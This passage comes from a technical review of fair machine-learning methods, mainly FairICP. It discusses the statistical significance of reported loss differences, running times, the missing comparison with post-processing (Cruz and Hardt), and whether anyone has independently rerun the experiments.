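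With 100 splits of 60/40, the factor is 0.01 + 0.67 = 0.68, so the standard error is 0.82 × S instead of the uncorrected 0.10 × S. Adding more splits barely reduces it, because the factor never falls below 0.67. Repeated splitting removes the chance effect of a particular division, but it is no substitute for a larger dataset. For the 2020 design, with 20 splits and a test set one third the size of the training set, the standard error is 0.62 × S. The correction is approximate because it assumes that the correlation between the results of different splits equals the test set's share of the data, which is 0.4 for the 60/40 splits.

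Calculating S requires the results for each split. The published standard deviations are enough for a cautious check that treats the two methods' losses as uncorrelated. This overstates the standard error if the losses tend to rise and fall together, as they usually do. A difference of about two standard errors or more is significant at the 5% level.

| FairICP compared with | Difference in loss | Cautious standard error | Ratio |
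|---|---|---|---|
| HGR, crime with three races | 0.178 | 0.056 | 3.2 |
| FDL, crime with three races | 0.203 | 0.397 | 0.5 |
| FDL, crime with one race | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.3 |
| HGR, ACSIncome | 0.005 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| HGR, Adult | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| HGR, COMPAS | 0.041 | 0.037 | 1.1 |

Only the advantage over HGR with three races passes this check. The others could still be significant in a paired comparison. For FDL with one race, the ratio would be 1.3 if the correlation between the two losses across splits were 0.95, and 3.0 if it were 0.99. Publishing the paired differences would show whether the other advantages are significant, without extra computation.

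The comparison with FDL on three races depends on whether FDL's reported standard deviation of 0.48, about ten times that of the other methods, is correct. If it is a misprint for 0.048, the ratio rises to 3.7 and FairICP's advantage is secure. If it is correct, some FDL runs probably did worse than a constant prediction, and the typical run may have been much closer to FairICP than the average suggests. FDL's weakness would then be that its training sometimes fails, not that its predictions are consistently poor, and a median would have distinguished the two.

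The spread in loss across splits also gives some information about stability. With about 2,100 test cases on COMPAS, the random choice of test cases alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.01. The ordinary model's standard deviation is also 0.01, while FairICP and the reduction have 0.02, HGR has 0.04 and GerryFair has 0.07. HGR's average loss of 0.443 is also close to the 0.47 of a constant prediction, so some of its runs may have collapsed to nearly constant predictions.

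None of these calculations accounts for variation from tuning. Lai and Guan tuned every method once on the full dataset, so the standard deviations do not include it.

### Running times

Lai and Guan timed each method with neural networks. Each figure is the number of seconds needed to produce one point on the trade-off curve, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Crime, one race | Crime, three races | ACSIncome | Adult | COMPAS |
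|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairICP | 29 | 35 | 681 | 293 | 60 |
| HGR | 15 | 18 | 310 | 98 | 61 |
| FDL | 29 | 39 | – | 289 | 68 |
| GerryFair | – | – | 2,834 | 1,487 | 195 |
| Reduction | – | – | – | 334 | 171 |

FairICP takes about as long as FDL, so making the copies by permutation adds little time. It takes two to three times as long as HGR on every dataset except COMPAS, although the paper describes it as only slightly slower. The difference hardly matters for a single model, since one fit on ACSIncome takes 681 seconds, or just over 11 minutes. Evaluating six penalty weights on 100 splits of ACSIncome takes about 4.7 days if the fits are run one after another. A single fit on the full 1.6 million rows would take about three hours if the time grows in proportion to the data.

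### The missing comparison with post-processing

The FairICP experiments do not include post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's decisions separately for each group. Cruz and Hardt compared 11,000 models on six datasets and found that post-processing matched or beat every other method they tested. The datasets were ACSIncome, four other tasks from the same census survey, and a version of MEPS.

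The researchers trained 1,000 models on each dataset, using 50 random choices of hyperparameters for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The learning algorithms were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. The fairness methods included two that transform the data and three that act during training, among them the exponentiated-gradient reduction. In the main experiments, the sensitive attribute was race, with four groups, and the fairness violation was the largest difference between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

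Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers usually required post-processing to achieve exactly equal error rates, while allowing other methods a small violation. Exact equality can reduce accuracy much more, because it may force the developer to randomise decisions for all groups but one. Cruz and Hardt instead use a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted violation. In one of their examples, allowing a difference of 0.05 removed the need for randomisation.

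The other mistake was to compare methods that start from models of different quality. A fairness method built on gradient boosting may beat post-processed logistic regression only because gradient boosting predicts better. To separate the effect of the fairness method from that of the underlying model, Cruz and Hardt use what they call unprocessing, in which they take a fair model and choose new group thresholds that maximise accuracy without any fairness condition.

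Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 86% and a violation of 0.15, while a model trained with a penalty has 84% and 0.02. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the penalised model's accuracy only to 85%, its underlying scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Post-processing the ordinary model to a violation of 0.02 should then give an accuracy of at least 84%.

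On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, selected the most accurate on validation data, and post-processed that single model to different levels of fairness violation. On test data, the resulting curve matched or beat all the other models at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. The selected model always used gradient boosting. On three of the five census tasks it came from a fairness method, which suggests the method produced better scores as well as fairer ones. Post-processing was also much faster, since the reduction took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

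Theory gives a reason to expect this result. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal fair predictor, and gradient boosting probably comes close to the optimal score on large tables of this kind. Cruz and Hardt did not study images or text.

*IFFair* (2025), a paper on a method that reweights the training cases, contains an example of the second mistake. It compares the accuracy of many fairness methods on seven datasets. On a dataset of law students, the ordinary model is 71% accurate, while a fairness method labelled 2NB is 91% accurate. On MEPS, the figures are 79% and 86%. A fairness condition alone should not produce gains this large, so the two models probably differ in their learning algorithm or in how they weight the classes. Readers therefore can't use this comparison to measure how much accuracy is lost to the fairness condition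 itself.

For yes-or-no outcomes and a few groups, these findings weaken the case for adversarial training when the law allows decisions to use A. A fair test of FairICP on Adult and COMPAS would include a post-processed model based on gradient boosting. But Cruz and Hardt tested no adversarial method, numerical outcome or continuous attribute, so their results do not apply to the crime data with three continuous attributes, where FairICP has its clearest advantage. ACSIncome is an intermediate case because Lai and Guan treat age as continuous, and a developer would have to divide it into bands to set group thresholds. Lai and Guan suggest that inverse conditional permutation could help extend post-processing to several attributes.

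*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) supports the finding that enforcing equalized odds reduces accuracy only slightly on ACSIncome. With two groups, a method aimed at equalized odds reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.14 to 0.03 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.08 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. The paper's own methods, which are designed to satisfy several fairness conditions at once, had an accuracy of 75%. The loss of accuracy on this dataset seems to depend more on how many conditions the developer imposes than on which method enforces equalized odds.

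### Whether anyone has repeated the experiments

No independent group seems to have published a rerun of FairICP. The one rerun of FDL is by Lai and Guan, who had an interest in the outcome because FairICP is their own method. Their list of settings for FDL does not include a weight for the covariance penalty, which Romano and colleagues added to make training more stable. If the rerun left this penalty out, it tested a less stable version of FDL, which could help explain the large spread with three races.

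Other work on the crime data gives only a rough check. With one continuous race attribute, Xi and Yu's reweighting method lowered the share of variance explained from 63% to about 53% and cut their measure of violation by about 94%. FairICP lowered the share of variance explained from 66% to 61% and cut KPC by 88%. The two measures of dependence differ, so these results don't show that either method is better. In both cases, removing most of the dependence on one attribute lowered explained variance by 5 to 10 percentage points.

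Petrulionyte and colleagues study a weaker condition, equal average predictions, and include neither FDL nor FairICP, but their experimental design would suit a rerun. In their main benchmark of 21 datasets, they set three limits on the violation using validation data, chose each method's most accurate setting that met each limit, and then compared errors on the test data. They repeated this with 11 random seeds and reported how often each method won, including the best and worst seeds. One of their two algorithms had the highest average win rate at all three limits, though results varied considerably between seeds. On the crime data they used only five splits, but they plotted medians and quartiles, which a single failed run cannot distort as it may have distorted FDL's average.
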